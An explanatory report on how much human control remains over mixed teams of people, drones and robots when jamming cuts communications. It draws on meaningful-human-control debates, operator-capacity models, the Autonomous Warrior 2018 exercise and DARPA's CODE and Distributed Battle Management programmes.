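# Human control of mixed teams of people and autonomous systems when communications are jammed

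## What the human does in a mixed system, and what jamming takes away

Armed forces now deploy people, crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots and software from different makers as one system. Sensors send what they detect to people, and people send decisions back to machines, over radio and satellite links. Opponents therefore attack these links, mostly by jamming, which means transmitting noise until a receiver can no longer pick out the real message. Terrain and distance can have the same effect. The military term for a place where any of these makes communication unreliable is a communications-denied environment.

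Jamming may prevent the person whose job is to approve or stop an attack from reaching the weapon that carries it out. How much human control then remains depends on which jobs that person had, which of them were finished before contact ended, and how the link failed.

### Parts that can work alone

Engineers call such a whole a system of systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gave the definition that the field still uses, which has two tests. The parts must be able to do something useful on their own if the whole is taken apart. They must also actually run independently, with separate owners or commanders, and continue to operate for purposes outside the whole. Size and geographic spread do not matter. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries, fighters and command centres passes if its parts can and do operate separately, even if all of them sit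 on one ship. A single missile does not qualify, because its motor, body and sensor are no use apart. The entry *Systems of Systems (SoS)* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, keeps both tests. It adds that parts engineers understand well can still behave unexpectedly once combined, and that testing the whole from end to end is often too expensive. The mixed forces discussed here are also heterogeneous, meaning that their parts differ in kind and ability.

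One drone with one pilot is a different case because neither the ground station nor the aircraft can attack alone. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, reproduces the British government's 2012 statement to parliament that all use of the Reaper drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. Jamming that cuts the link between crew and aircraft therefore prevents further attacks, whatever else the aircraft does.

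In a system of systems, the same loss of communications leaves several machines working, as designers intend. Maier pointed out that independent parts duplicate one another's abilities, so the whole costs more than a single purpose-built system, but that in air defence the duplication is worth the extra cost in combat. Such networks can fall back suddenly during a battle to looser arrangements, down to one anti-aircraft gunner working alone with binoculars. Since, on Maier's account, the command and communications network joins the parts into a whole, jamming separates them but leaves them working.

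In Maier's fallback, the last working part is a human gunner. If an uncrewed drone replaces the gunner, that part has a sensor and a weapon but nobody aboard. The gunner also has military training, which does not depend on a link. Maier counted this training as part of what coordinates an air defence system because it ties each soldier to the group's purpose. When orders cannot reach them, soldiers can still act sensibly by following the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and limits, while a drone has only what people loaded into it.

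### The operator as one component

*Cyber-Physical Command-Guided Swarm* (Cruise, Blasch and colleagues, 2019) proposed a force of air, ground, sea, undersea and space vehicles under one person, and described that person as the part of the system that makes the high-level decisions. The operator sets objectives, gives direction, makes corrections and delegates the rest. Software breaks each objective into plans and each plan into tasks, down to the signals that move a particular sensor or weapon. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in when needed while machines do the moment-to-moment work. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a survey of remote manipulation for space work, the supervisor sends the machine goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The machine sends back reports of progress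 and difficulties and, on request, raw sensor data.

Engineers can assess an operator as they would a radar, by how much the operator can handle at once, how long a response takes, and which connections the operator depends on and where they sit in the network. A person can follow only so many machines. The response time includes the time for a picture to arrive, for someone to understand it and for an order to travel back, and the target may move in the meantime. An operator who reaches a drone through a crewed aircraft loses the drone when that aircraft drops out of the network, even if nobody has jammed the operator. People also vary more than radars do. *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, a report by Marathe, Files and colleagues on mixed teams with poor communications, makes human variability one of its four research areas because, in its view, a system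 that combines human and machine decisions should account for that variability directly.

The component view describes how a person performs in a system but not what that person is responsible for. Unlike a radar that fails, an operator who approves an unlawful attack is answerable for it. Much of the dispute about jammed weapons arises because the same person has to be both a component with a delay and the one who answers for the outcome.

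### Seven jobs and the link

A person can do seven jobs around an attack, and they differ a good deal in what they need from the link.

| Job | Possible before launch? | Needs a working link at the moment of attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Yes | No |
| Choose the target | Yes for a known object; otherwise only as a description | Yes, if the object turns up after launch |
| Approve the attack | Yes, on the information available then | Yes, if approval depends on what the machine finds |
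| Watch | No | Yes, from machine to person |
| Update the orders | No | Yes, from person to machine |
| Abort | Only as a preset condition, such as a time limit | Yes, from person to machine |
| Review | No, it comes afterwards | No, but it needs a surviving record |

Choosing and approving targets are tasks that can easily pass from the person to the machine. A British doctrine note of 2011, which Article 36 quoted at length, described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. A person still sets the goal and describes the target in both versions, but in the second nobody looks at the particular object before the weapon hits it. A force whose links keep failing has an obvious reason to take that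 step, since jamming stops the drone's reports from reaching the supervisor.

The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when, according to *Limits on autonomy in weapon systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The gap between activation and attack can run from hours to months. SIPRI called this a distance in time, space and understanding between the decision and its effect. The user also can no longer decide not to shoot, unless someone supervising the weapon has the time and means to step in.

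That makes aborting the hardest job to do in advance. A preset limit can end an attack only for a reason somebody foresaw, such as an hour having passed. If a bus drives into the area after launch, the limit can't stop the attack in response unless somebody planned for buses and the sensor can recognise one. Watching and aborting also use opposite directions of the link, and a jammer may block only one. The operator may then see the attack clearly but be unable to stop it, or be able to stop it but have no picture on which to base that decision.

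Review depends partly on the link when a weapon destroys itself on impact. If the weapon sent nothing before it struck, investigators have the launch records and the damage, but little evidence of what happened in between.

### Four kinds of bad link

"Jammed" covers several conditions, and they take different jobs away.

On a slow link every message arrives, but late. Sheridan recounted that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly delay disrupts a person steering a remote arm or vehicle. Operators could cope by moving a little, stopping, waiting for the picture and moving again. Supervisory control was a better solution, because delay does far less harm to a goal than to a steering command. It also helped without delay when a machine had to react faster than a distant person could. So a slow link pushes the operator from steering towards setting goals, but the operator still has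 a role and can, for example, abort an attack that takes longer than the delay.

An intermittent link passes messages in bursts, so information may be out of date when it arrives. An approval may reach a drone ten minutes after the operator sent it, when the truck it concerned has left and another has parked in its place. An operator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the drone is jammed, destroyed or finished. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper written by Roff with Richard Moyes of Article 36, made it a condition of control that a person starts the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. On an intermittent link, that condition can stop being met while the message is in transit.

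A link that carries false messages is in one respect worse than a lost link, because it appears to work and nothing in the system reacts as it would to a loss. An opponent who can insert convincing messages may show the operator a false picture or send the machine a false order. Maier noted a civilian version of this weakness in the Internet, whose routing relied on a "good intentions" model that misbehaving nodes could disrupt, by accident or on purpose.

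With no link, the machine follows its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever people have set it to do when contact ends, such as return, circle, land, or carry on with the task. From then on, people influence it only through decisions they made earlier. A lost link is hard to distinguish from an intermittent one because the machine can detect only how long it has gone without a valid message, so somebody has to decide in advance how much silence counts as a loss. Forces sometimes cause the silence themselves by switching off their transmitters so that an opponent cannot locate them.

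Losing satellite navigation is different from losing the communications link, although the same opponent often attacks both. Navigation satellites broadcast signals that a receiver uses to work out its position, but they do not carry orders or return pictures. A drone that loses these signals may still be in full contact with its operator, who can guide it using its camera. If it loses only the link, it can still work out its position but cannot receive instructions. Losing both is worse than the two losses added together, because a drone without a link relies on limits loaded before launch, and those limits are often geographic. A rule that confines attacks to a certain valley depends on the drone's estimate of where the valley is, and a false navigation signal can shift that estimate without affecting the communications link.

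### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels commonly describe the human role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets, and no person can approve or stop the attack.

Some writers use these terms differently. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) reserve "in the loop" for a user who has complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. By their definition, someone who planned a drone's mission and then lost contact with it might still be on the loop, though by the more common definition they would not be. Cruise and colleagues applied both terms to the one swarm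 they proposed, calling its display "in the loop" and its command "on the loop".

Cowen and Williams draw a more useful distinction between management by consent, where the machine acts only if a person approves, and management by exception, where it acts unless a person objects. They prefer consent because people who only wait for exceptions tend to trust the automation and stop checking it, but they accept management by exception when there is almost no time to respond. The distinction also matters under jamming. Losing the link stops an attack that needs consent, but lets one managed by exception go ahead, which moves the human from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone having chosen it.

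The label that fits a system can therefore change during a mission. Suppose an operator launches a drone against an area. For the first twenty minutes, it needs the operator's approval before every attack. Then the operator, busy with other vehicles, switches it to attack unless stopped. Ten minutes later the link drops, and five minutes after that it returns. All three labels have applied during one flight, so "human-on-the-loop system" describes the drone accurately for only part of the flight. Labels can also differ between functions at the same moment. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate a weapon's mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition may move and trigger by itself while a person has done the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets through motion detectors, but by their account its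 trigger is not autonomous.

Even when a person approves every shot, the weapon is beyond that person's control for some time. In *Target profiles*, Moyes describes sensing, analysis and the application of force as a process that runs inside an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement. For a guided missile, that envelope may last seconds, but jamming can extend it to the rest of the flight.

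### Meaningful human control

The phrase that now dominates the debate, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36. Its 2013 paper responded to British assurances that weapons would always remain under human control by calling for meaningful human control over individual attacks. People planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and those people must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, later gave two reasons for the demand. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. States had yet to define the threshold for "meaningful", and the group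 defended that openness as an invitation to negotiate. Others adopted the phrase more readily than its content. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what people were meant to control. Competing theories of the idea have since multiplied.

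Jamming creates a problem for all of them. If control requires a communications link, an opponent with a transmitter can remove meaningful human control of a weapon. If control doesn't require a link, it must consist of what people did before contact ended, and then it is hard to say why a weapon that somebody programmed carefully and released for a month would not also be under control.

Article 36's own texts support different answers on whether setting a mission's parameters in advance gives people enough control. In 2013 it held that doing so is "clearly not sufficient", since people would do that much for any autonomous weapon. In 2016 it treated control as a matter of degree. For environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation mean less control, partly because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intent may change. It added that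 a weapon operating over a longer period may need some capacity for timely intervention, which implies that a short enough attack might not. Roff and Moyes went further and allowed intervention by "another system, process, or human". On a generous reading, an onboard timer could replace the person with the abort button, though they also insisted that no weapon may move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it.

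SIPRI's proposals also include some controls that can be set before launch and one that needs a working link. Limits on targets, area and duration can be set in advance, as can a choice to use the weapon only where there are no civilians, but a supervisor needs the link to deactivate the weapon. SIPRI judged, on military grounds alone, that in most foreseeable combat a person would have to stay at least in a supervisory role to handle situations that nobody had programmed the machine to address. It expected unpredictability to remain a problem however capable the machines became. If that is right, a force that sets careful limits and then loses the link keeps some control but loses the part meant for unforeseen situations. Roff and Moyes expected politics to decide how much control must remain for it to count as "meaningful", since no measurement would settle the question.

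## One operator over air, land and sea vehicles

Measuring what one person can control is easier while the links work, and a multinational exercise in Australia did so in 2018. According to *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019), an account by the defence website SLDinfo, the exercise ran from 5 to 23 November at HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay. Australia's defence science organisation led it under The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand share defence research. The Australian Department of Defence (2018) called it the largest activity of its kind ever held by Western allies.

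### Seventeen vehicles, six of them real

One operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles through the command system, Allied IMPACT (AIM). Six were real, including aircraft, ground vehicles and sea vehicles, and the other eleven were simulated. AIM joined 22 components from 14 organisations. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) credits all five TTCP countries with parts of it. The seven military experts who judged it came from all of those countries except New Zealand. In one scenario, described in Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay*, a fishing boat suspected of smuggling arms enters the bay and its crew throw the weapons overboard during the chase. Underwater vehicles then find the weapons and identify them by serial number.

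The operator did not steer each vehicle. AIM drew up plans for groups of them, suggested where a threat was most likely to appear, displayed what each vehicle was doing and recorded the mission for later review.

In six live trials, an experienced AIM operator ran the system while the seven experts watched and rated it. In seven simulated trials, each about an hour long with 35 tasks, the experts operated it themselves. Operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder, give or take 28, and 69 seconds to answer a question from their commander, give or take 45. More than 95% of their answers were correct. The experts rated their awareness of the situation as high and the workload as acceptable, although operators dropped some less valuable tasks to keep up. Trust varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to an immature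 system or to the experts' limited understanding of it. All seven experts thought AIM could shorten response times in future use, and six thought it could reduce the number of operators.

The list of measures also included the accuracy of weapon engagements, but the summary of results gives no figure for it. None of the measures concerned lost contact, so the figures describe an operator who can communicate with the vehicles. In other tests, developers deliberately cut the link to a team of aircraft.

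### Software that checks a strike before a person decides

One component of AIM was the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. Canada's defence research agency developed this software after a few trials in which the crew of an uncrewed aircraft lost track of the situation while engaging a target, and the mission failed. It guides a crew through ten steps between identifying a target and releasing a weapon. Two of the steps require permission from a superior, called the "tasking authority" in the software.

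The crew first complete a checklist confirming that the target is who or what they think it is, and their commander asks the authority for permission to use force. The crew then plan the attack and estimate the harm it might do to people and property nearby, and the commander asks for permission to release the weapon. The authority can grant either request, or refuse it and return the checklist with the weak items marked. Somebody has to keep the target in view throughout, and a shared display shows everyone which steps are complete.

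At Jervis Bay the software estimated the likely harm automatically. It took data from AIM on what each vehicle could do and which vehicles the planner was considering, then checked whether the intended effect was lethal. Its designers had loaded it with international humanitarian law, standard procedures and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may use weapons. The software cannot authorise a strike, but if a proposed strike fails the check, it blocks the strike and offers the authority an alternative, such as a non-lethal one.

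Four of the seven military users named this part of AIM among the system's three best things. One said that "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", and another found it the most trustworthy part of the system. These comments are the main evidence for it. A large military exercise gave only indirect support for the theory of trust behind the software, because it combined so many prototypes that the evaluators could not test any one of them separately. IEEE SMC (2024), an engineering society's newsletter, therefore overstated the result when it described the theory as validated in that exercise.

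The reassurance that users described may also lead an operator to treat a passed check as a reason to attack. This could happen if the operator accepts the designers' view that operators need not know how the check works in detail, only that it protects against unlawful or mistaken strikes. Article 36's objection to a person pressing "fire" because of a computer's output would then apply, even though the tasking authority had given permission twice.

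If jamming cuts the crew off from the tasking authority, no permission arrives and the process stops, which is the safe outcome. If it cuts them off from the vehicles, the software has no fresh data for its check, and the crew can no longer keep the target in view. Because the software ran as part of the operator's command system, a vehicle that carries on alone with an earlier permission does so without a new check.

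### How many machines one person can manage

The standard estimate of an operator's capacity is fan-out, a term from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It is based on how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to bring it back up (interaction time).

Number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

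If a machine can be left alone for 4 minutes and each contact takes 1 minute, one operator can handle an estimated five machines (4 ÷ 1 + 1). The operator spends the first minute on machine A, the second on B, and so on to E in the fifth. A has then been alone for 4 minutes and needs attention again. The "plus one" is the machine the operator is dealing with while the other four work alone.

This leaves the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each machine in the example takes up 20% of the operator's time, so a 70% limit allows three machines.

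Cummings and Mitchell objected mainly that the formula omits waiting time. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a second machine in trouble has to queue. A machine may also wait seconds or minutes before the operator notices that it needs help. They added both kinds of waiting to the interaction time. In the example, an extra minute of waiting per contact reduces the estimate to 4 ÷ 2 + 1, or three machines. In their simulation, an operator supervised four identical drones attacking air defences. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of unnoticed problems. Even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, which should shorten the queues, the prediction fell by 36%.

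Their drones were all alike, as the formula assumes. An operator who turns from an aircraft to an underwater vehicle has to recall different abilities, limits and controls. If that adds 30 seconds to each one-minute contact, the estimate drops from five machines (4 ÷ 1 + 1) to three (4 ÷ 1.5 + 1 is about 3.7, rounded down). Olsen and Goodrich expected a similar effect even with identical robots, because each extra robot gives the operator more to remember and so makes every contact harder.

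Neglect time depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed a problem, such as a robot wandering into a dead end, and stepped in before the robot had detected it. People who distrust a robot step in sooner. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, therefore split neglect time into what the robot can do and how the person chooses to divide attention. Across three experiments, this version predicted capacity better than the older formulas, which overestimated it. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reached the opposite conclusion, that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. It relied on mathematics and simulation, however, while Perkins compared predictions with measured performance, so Perkins is the better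 guide to real operators.

For one person to manage seventeen vehicles separately, each must be able to work alone for sixteen times as long as the operator spends on each contact. Commanding them in groups lowers that requirement, which makes the seventeen vehicles at Jervis Bay less surprising. Perkins found that group control is necessary at large scale but makes it harder to see and direct any single machine. To stop a particular attack, an operator must be able to see and direct the machine involved.

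### Twelve vehicles reconnect at once

The formula works only if the vehicles need attention at different times. Jamming breaks this assumption because the operator cannot attend to any vehicle during an outage, and they may all need help in the same minute when contact returns.

If twelve vehicles regain contact at the same time and each needs 40 seconds of the operator's attention, the operator takes 8 minutes to deal with them all. The last vehicle waits 7 minutes 20 seconds for its turn, on top of the outage.

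By the formula, one person can manage these twelve vehicles if each can be left alone for 7 minutes 20 seconds. After a ten-minute outage, all twelve have passed that limit before the operator can attend to any of them. If each can be left for only 4 minutes, the formula allows seven vehicles, and an operator with twelve never clears the queue. Four minutes 40 seconds after starting on the queue, the operator has dealt with seven, and the first needs attention again while five are still waiting for their first turn.

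Forty seconds may also be too short. Operators at Jervis Bay needed 69 seconds on average just to answer a commander's question, and twelve contacts of that length would take nearly 14 minutes.

When the link is restored, a vehicle can report and receive orders, but the operator does not yet know what to order. Cummings and Mitchell describe a contact as including finding out what the problem is, solving it, sending the solution and getting some response. After an outage, the operator also has to find out what the vehicle did while out of contact and whether its target is still the right one. Until then, the vehicle is still acting on decisions made before the jamming began.

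The effect of waiting in the queue depends on whether a vehicle needs approval to attack. The ninth vehicle waits 5 minutes 20 seconds. If it needs approval, it may lose its target, which is a military disadvantage. If it attacks unless someone objects, and its attack is due in three minutes, it will strike before the operator has looked at it. This would usually be called "human on the loop", because the link works and the operator could stop the vehicle, but in practice nobody is supervising it.

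The order of the queue therefore matters a great deal. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues warned in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011) that failing to attend to urgent tasks in time can be catastrophic. In the simulations on scheduling and team size, robots surveyed an area much more slowly when the operator served them in order of arrival than under another rule. After jamming, the order of arrival may depend on little more than which radio recovered first. Software could put the vehicles closest to attacking first, provided that their reports are current and genuine. A force's rules on giving authority back to a machine could also bar every reconnected vehicle from attacking until the operator has attended to it.

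### Workload and trust in recent experiments

Vehicles that drop out and return also change how many the operator has to follow. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect workload in two online studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. The number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next in the first study (16 people) and by up to sixteen in the second (18 people).

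Small changes in the number of drones hardly affected accuracy. After a small decrease, people tended to report a workload at least as high as that of people who had watched the lower number throughout. Losing a couple of drones to jamming may therefore do little to reduce the operator's workload. Adding eight or more drones at once made people less accurate, and several participants described large jumps as stressful or disorienting. Twelve vehicles returning together would be a jump of that size. The task was only to notice a missing drone, which software can usually do, so the studies are better evidence about attention than about command.

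Hunt and colleagues suggest increasing operators' workload in small steps. After jamming, that would mean returning vehicles to the operator's display a few at a time. This would probably help the operator, but the vehicles held back would go unsupervised for longer, so it makes sense only if those vehicles cannot attack in the meantime.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports an experiment in which 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model in three increasingly difficult scenarios. Operators were under less pressure while the swarm completed its tasks without help, but pressure rose when a sequence of tasks failed and they had to work out new instructions with the language model. A lost link is likely to produce the same pattern, in which a quiet period is followed by several failures at once.

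Evidence on trust is harder to apply, partly because much of it comes from simulators. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with a virtual robot expressed more confident trust in it, based on how reliably it performed. Those with a real robot beside them trusted it conditionally and kept its autonomy to a minimum. The virtual setting may be the closer match for an operator who sees distant vehicles only through a screen, even when the vehicles are real. Simulator studies may therefore not overstate that operator's trust.

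Trust based on past performance becomes over-trust when conditions change and the operator does not adjust. Jamming changes conditions abruptly, and a vehicle that was reliable with fresh orders may be much less reliable with old ones. Cummings and Mitchell warned that in unfamiliar conditions an operator may not understand enough to tell whether the automation is working. Over-trust would also make the queue after an outage look better than it is. An operator who glances at each of the twelve vehicles for ten seconds clears them all in 2 minutes, which would look like an improvement in a record of response times.

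Operators sometimes lose trust in autonomous systems over time rather than coming to over-trust them. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) had a person secretly play the part of an autonomous teammate in a simulated drone crew. Trust in the supposed machine fell over time, and not only in the teams that performed badly. An operator with too little trust checks every vehicle at length, which makes the queue longer.

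### Central command or local decisions

Letting the vehicles make more decisions among themselves can reduce the queue. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, compared three arrangements. In a centralised swarm, one command post decides for all the vehicles. In a decentralised swarm, the vehicles decide by exchanging messages. In a hybrid, the command post decides the mission and the vehicles decide the details. The ratings below come from their reading of earlier research, with no participants or new trials.

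| Measure | Decentralised | Hybrid | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| How predictable the swarm is | Low | Medium | High |
| How well a person fits into the system | Low | Low | High |
| Ability to adapt | Low | High | High |
| Efficiency | Medium | High | High |
| Tolerance of faults | High | High | Medium, with backups |
| Robust communications | High | High | Medium, with backups |

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's ratings do not support their conclusion that centralised designs with backup command posts and alternative message routes do best on every measure. The hybrid design scores the same as the centralised one on efficiency and adaptability, and higher on fault tolerance and communications. The centralised design scores higher only on predictability and on how well a person fits into the system. Those are strong reasons to prefer it for weapons, but both advantages depend on the command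 post staying in contact.

They also recommend that vehicles in a centralised swarm be able to make local decisions if the command post fails. Under heavy jamming, such a swarm becomes decentralised. They consider it virtually impossible for an operator to approve individual decisions in a decentralised swarm, and they consider real-time supervision a poor fit. The operator can still set limits before the mission and review it afterwards. The change also comes without warning to an operator who has been working with a centralised swarm, which is more predictable.

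## Aircraft teams cut off from their commander

DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, has flown a team of drones that continued its mission after losing contact with the command post. The programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), ran until 2019 and produced software for drones that the armed forces already owned. A second DARPA programme from the same period kept a person closer to the drones, in the cockpit of a crewed aircraft. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets that fighter pilots will direct in much the same way.

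### One commander for every drone on the mission

According to *CODE*, DARPA's summary of its CODE programme, most American drones of the time needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator in continuous control, supported by numerous analysts, all relying on the data link. The programme aimed to put every drone on a mission under one commander. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems gave the early target as six or more aircraft per person. The commander would choose a mix of drone types to suit the mission, which would avoid depending on a single aircraft that carried everything and whose loss could be catastrophic.

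Under the plan, the drones would keep checking their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions. The commander would approve or reject these recommendations and order any change to the mission. This is management by consent, but the commander consents to the actions of a whole team, so a single approval might cover one drone's attack and the movements of five others. DARPA also wanted the drones to find and attack targets under established rules of engagement.

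Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew early versions of the software at China Lake, a naval weapons station in California, on a small drone called the RQ-23 Tigershark. The software controlled the drone's direction, height, speed and sensors. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work, as it reported in *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018).

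### Sixteen seconds for one picture

A distant commander has to see targets to approve attacks on them. But under CODE's technical specifications, developers should count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, about the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. Atherton quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, for this figure in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*.

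Time to send a picture = size of the picture ÷ speed of the link

A 100-kilobyte (800-kilobit) picture takes 16 seconds to arrive over a 50-kilobit-per-second link. If six aircraft share the link and each sends one picture, the last arrives after 96 seconds. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves no capacity for position reports or warnings, and no time to resend a picture that jamming has damaged.

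Suppose the six drones each find a vehicle at the same moment and ask the commander to confirm that it is a military target. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 220 metres while one picture arrives and 1.3 kilometres while all six arrive. The commander also needs a second picture to see whether the truck is turning off the road or whether people are walking towards it, and two pictures from each drone take more than three minutes.

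Scharre was more hopeful and thought the link could carry snapshots of military objects "maybe every other second". At 50 kilobits per second, each snapshot would be 12.5 kilobytes, an eighth of the size in the example. Atherton expected such pictures to be low-resolution but perhaps good enough for supervisors to keep track of what the drones were doing. Confirming a target takes more detail, because a blurred image can show that a drone is watching a vehicle on a road without showing whose vehicle it is.

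The software could also save time by cropping the picture tightly around the vehicle, or by sending only a short message giving the type of object, its position and how confident the software is. A 200-byte message would arrive in about a thirtieth of a second. But both methods remove information the commander might have used to disagree with the software. The crop may cut out a bus parked behind the truck, and the short message gives the commander nothing to check the software's conclusion against.

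The commander's approval takes very little data, so it can be sent over almost any link. A slow link therefore does little to stop a commander from approving attacks, but it makes it much harder to understand what the approval covers. The link would become too slow to meet Article 36's demand for adequate information about the target and its surroundings well before it stopped carrying approvals. This matters less for a fixed radar site that planners studied before take-off, but DARPA built CODE for highly mobile targets on land and at sea.

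### The drones at Yuma

DARPA ran the main tests over three weeks in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground, an army range in Arizona, with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones standing in for strike aircraft. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), a human mission commander gave the drones their objectives and supervised them at first. In the harder scenarios, they then operated without communications or satellite navigation for long periods. The drones divided the work among themselves, then searched for, located and engaged both planned targets and ones that appeared during the flight, while facing simulated air defences.

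In a final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigersharks took off from Yuma and joined up to 14 simulated aircraft. The mission team followed them all on one map in a small operations centre beside the runway. Over four runs, the team switched on simulated targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) reported that the drones achieved their objectives even with communications down and satellite navigation unavailable.

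Before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operator went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the drones kept what DARPA called "mission plan intent" and continued to exchange information and adapt to new targets and threats. The phrase resembles commander's intent, but the drones had only objectives and a set of tactics, without a soldier's judgement in applying them. Jean-Charles Ledé, who had managed CODE before moving to the Air Force's research laboratory, described these tactics as "play-based", like the prepared moves of a sports team, and said people could easily write new ones for a new mission. After the link failed, human influence on the drones therefore came partly from the commander's objectives and partly from whoever had written the plays.

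This made the drones more useful and harder to predict. Under the old rule, anyone who knew the programmed route could estimate the position of a drone that had lost contact. A CODE drone's next move depended on what it and the other drones had found since losing contact. The clearest example is the targets that appeared in mid-flight, after the commander had set the objectives. During an outage, the commander could neither see nor reject them. The plan for CODE was for the commander to approve team actions, but in these runs the drones worked "without live human direction". The designers intended this move from a human in the loop to a human out of it, whereas a drone that attacks unless someone objects makes the same move unintentionally when communications fail.

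That was in simulation, however. DARPA did not say whether an armed version would have to hold fire on a target nobody had approved, though rules of engagement could require it to.

The public reports also do not show how often the drones picked the wrong object, missed a real target or engaged something the commander would have refused. They mention no live weapons and no civilians, real or simulated. The reported result, "carried out mission objectives", is therefore useful evidence about teamwork and navigation under jamming, but it tells us little about whether a commander could answer for the drones' choices. The team could have tested this fairly inexpensively by showing the commander, after each run, every engagement made during the outage and asking which ones the commander would have approved. The share of refusals would measure how far the drones had departed from the commander's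 intent.

The Tigersharks' low speed is another reason for caution. They had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, and the testers scaled down the simulated threats to match. But a commander takes as long to study a picture in a fast battle as in a slow one, and a 50-kilobit link takes as long to deliver it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 2.7 kilometres in the 96 seconds that six pictures need, and one flying ten times as fast covers 27. The tests therefore probably gave the commander far more time per decision than a real mission would.

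The Navy's aviation command was to take over the CODE software and offer it to the other services. Ledé said it could also be used in crewed aircraft or ground vehicles.

### A pilot inside the formation

DARPA's second programme, Distributed Battle Management, addressed the same problem but gave its tools to pilots and to airborne battle managers, who direct other aircraft from their own. According to DARPA's programme summary, *DBM*, much of the existing planning software was designed on the assumption that communications would work. DARPA wanted aids that ran on each aircraft, so that a pilot who lost contact would still have a plan and a picture of the battle.

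The defence company BAE Systems developed much of the software, including one program to plan and adjust missions and another to merge data from different aircraft into a common picture. The company's description in ASDNews (2018) lists "interchangeable roles" as a feature, which presumably means that one aircraft can take over the job of another that drops out. When a link was available, the software compressed its messages and sent the most important first. It could also look for a way round a broken link. Jarrod Kallberg of BAE told C4ISRNET (2018) that two aircraft unable to communicate directly might still reach each other through a third.

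Ranking messages raises the same difficulty as cropping pictures. If the software ranks a report of a new enemy radar above a report of a civilian vehicle near the target, the vehicle report may arrive too late or not at all, and the pilot would have no sign that anything was missing. Somebody therefore has to decide before the mission that information about civilians ranks near the top.

Kallberg insisted that although the software could recommend when and how to shoot, an uncrewed aircraft would not release a weapon until a person had checked and agreed. C4ISRNET described the aim as keeping drones "on target" while their operators were temporarily out of touch. A drone could thus keep flying, watching and following a target through an outage, but it could not attack until someone regained contact and approved it. DARPA's accounts of the Yuma tests don't distinguish between continuing the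 mission and continuing the attack. Requiring approval also means that jamming can protect a target if it cuts off the drone before a person approves the shot.

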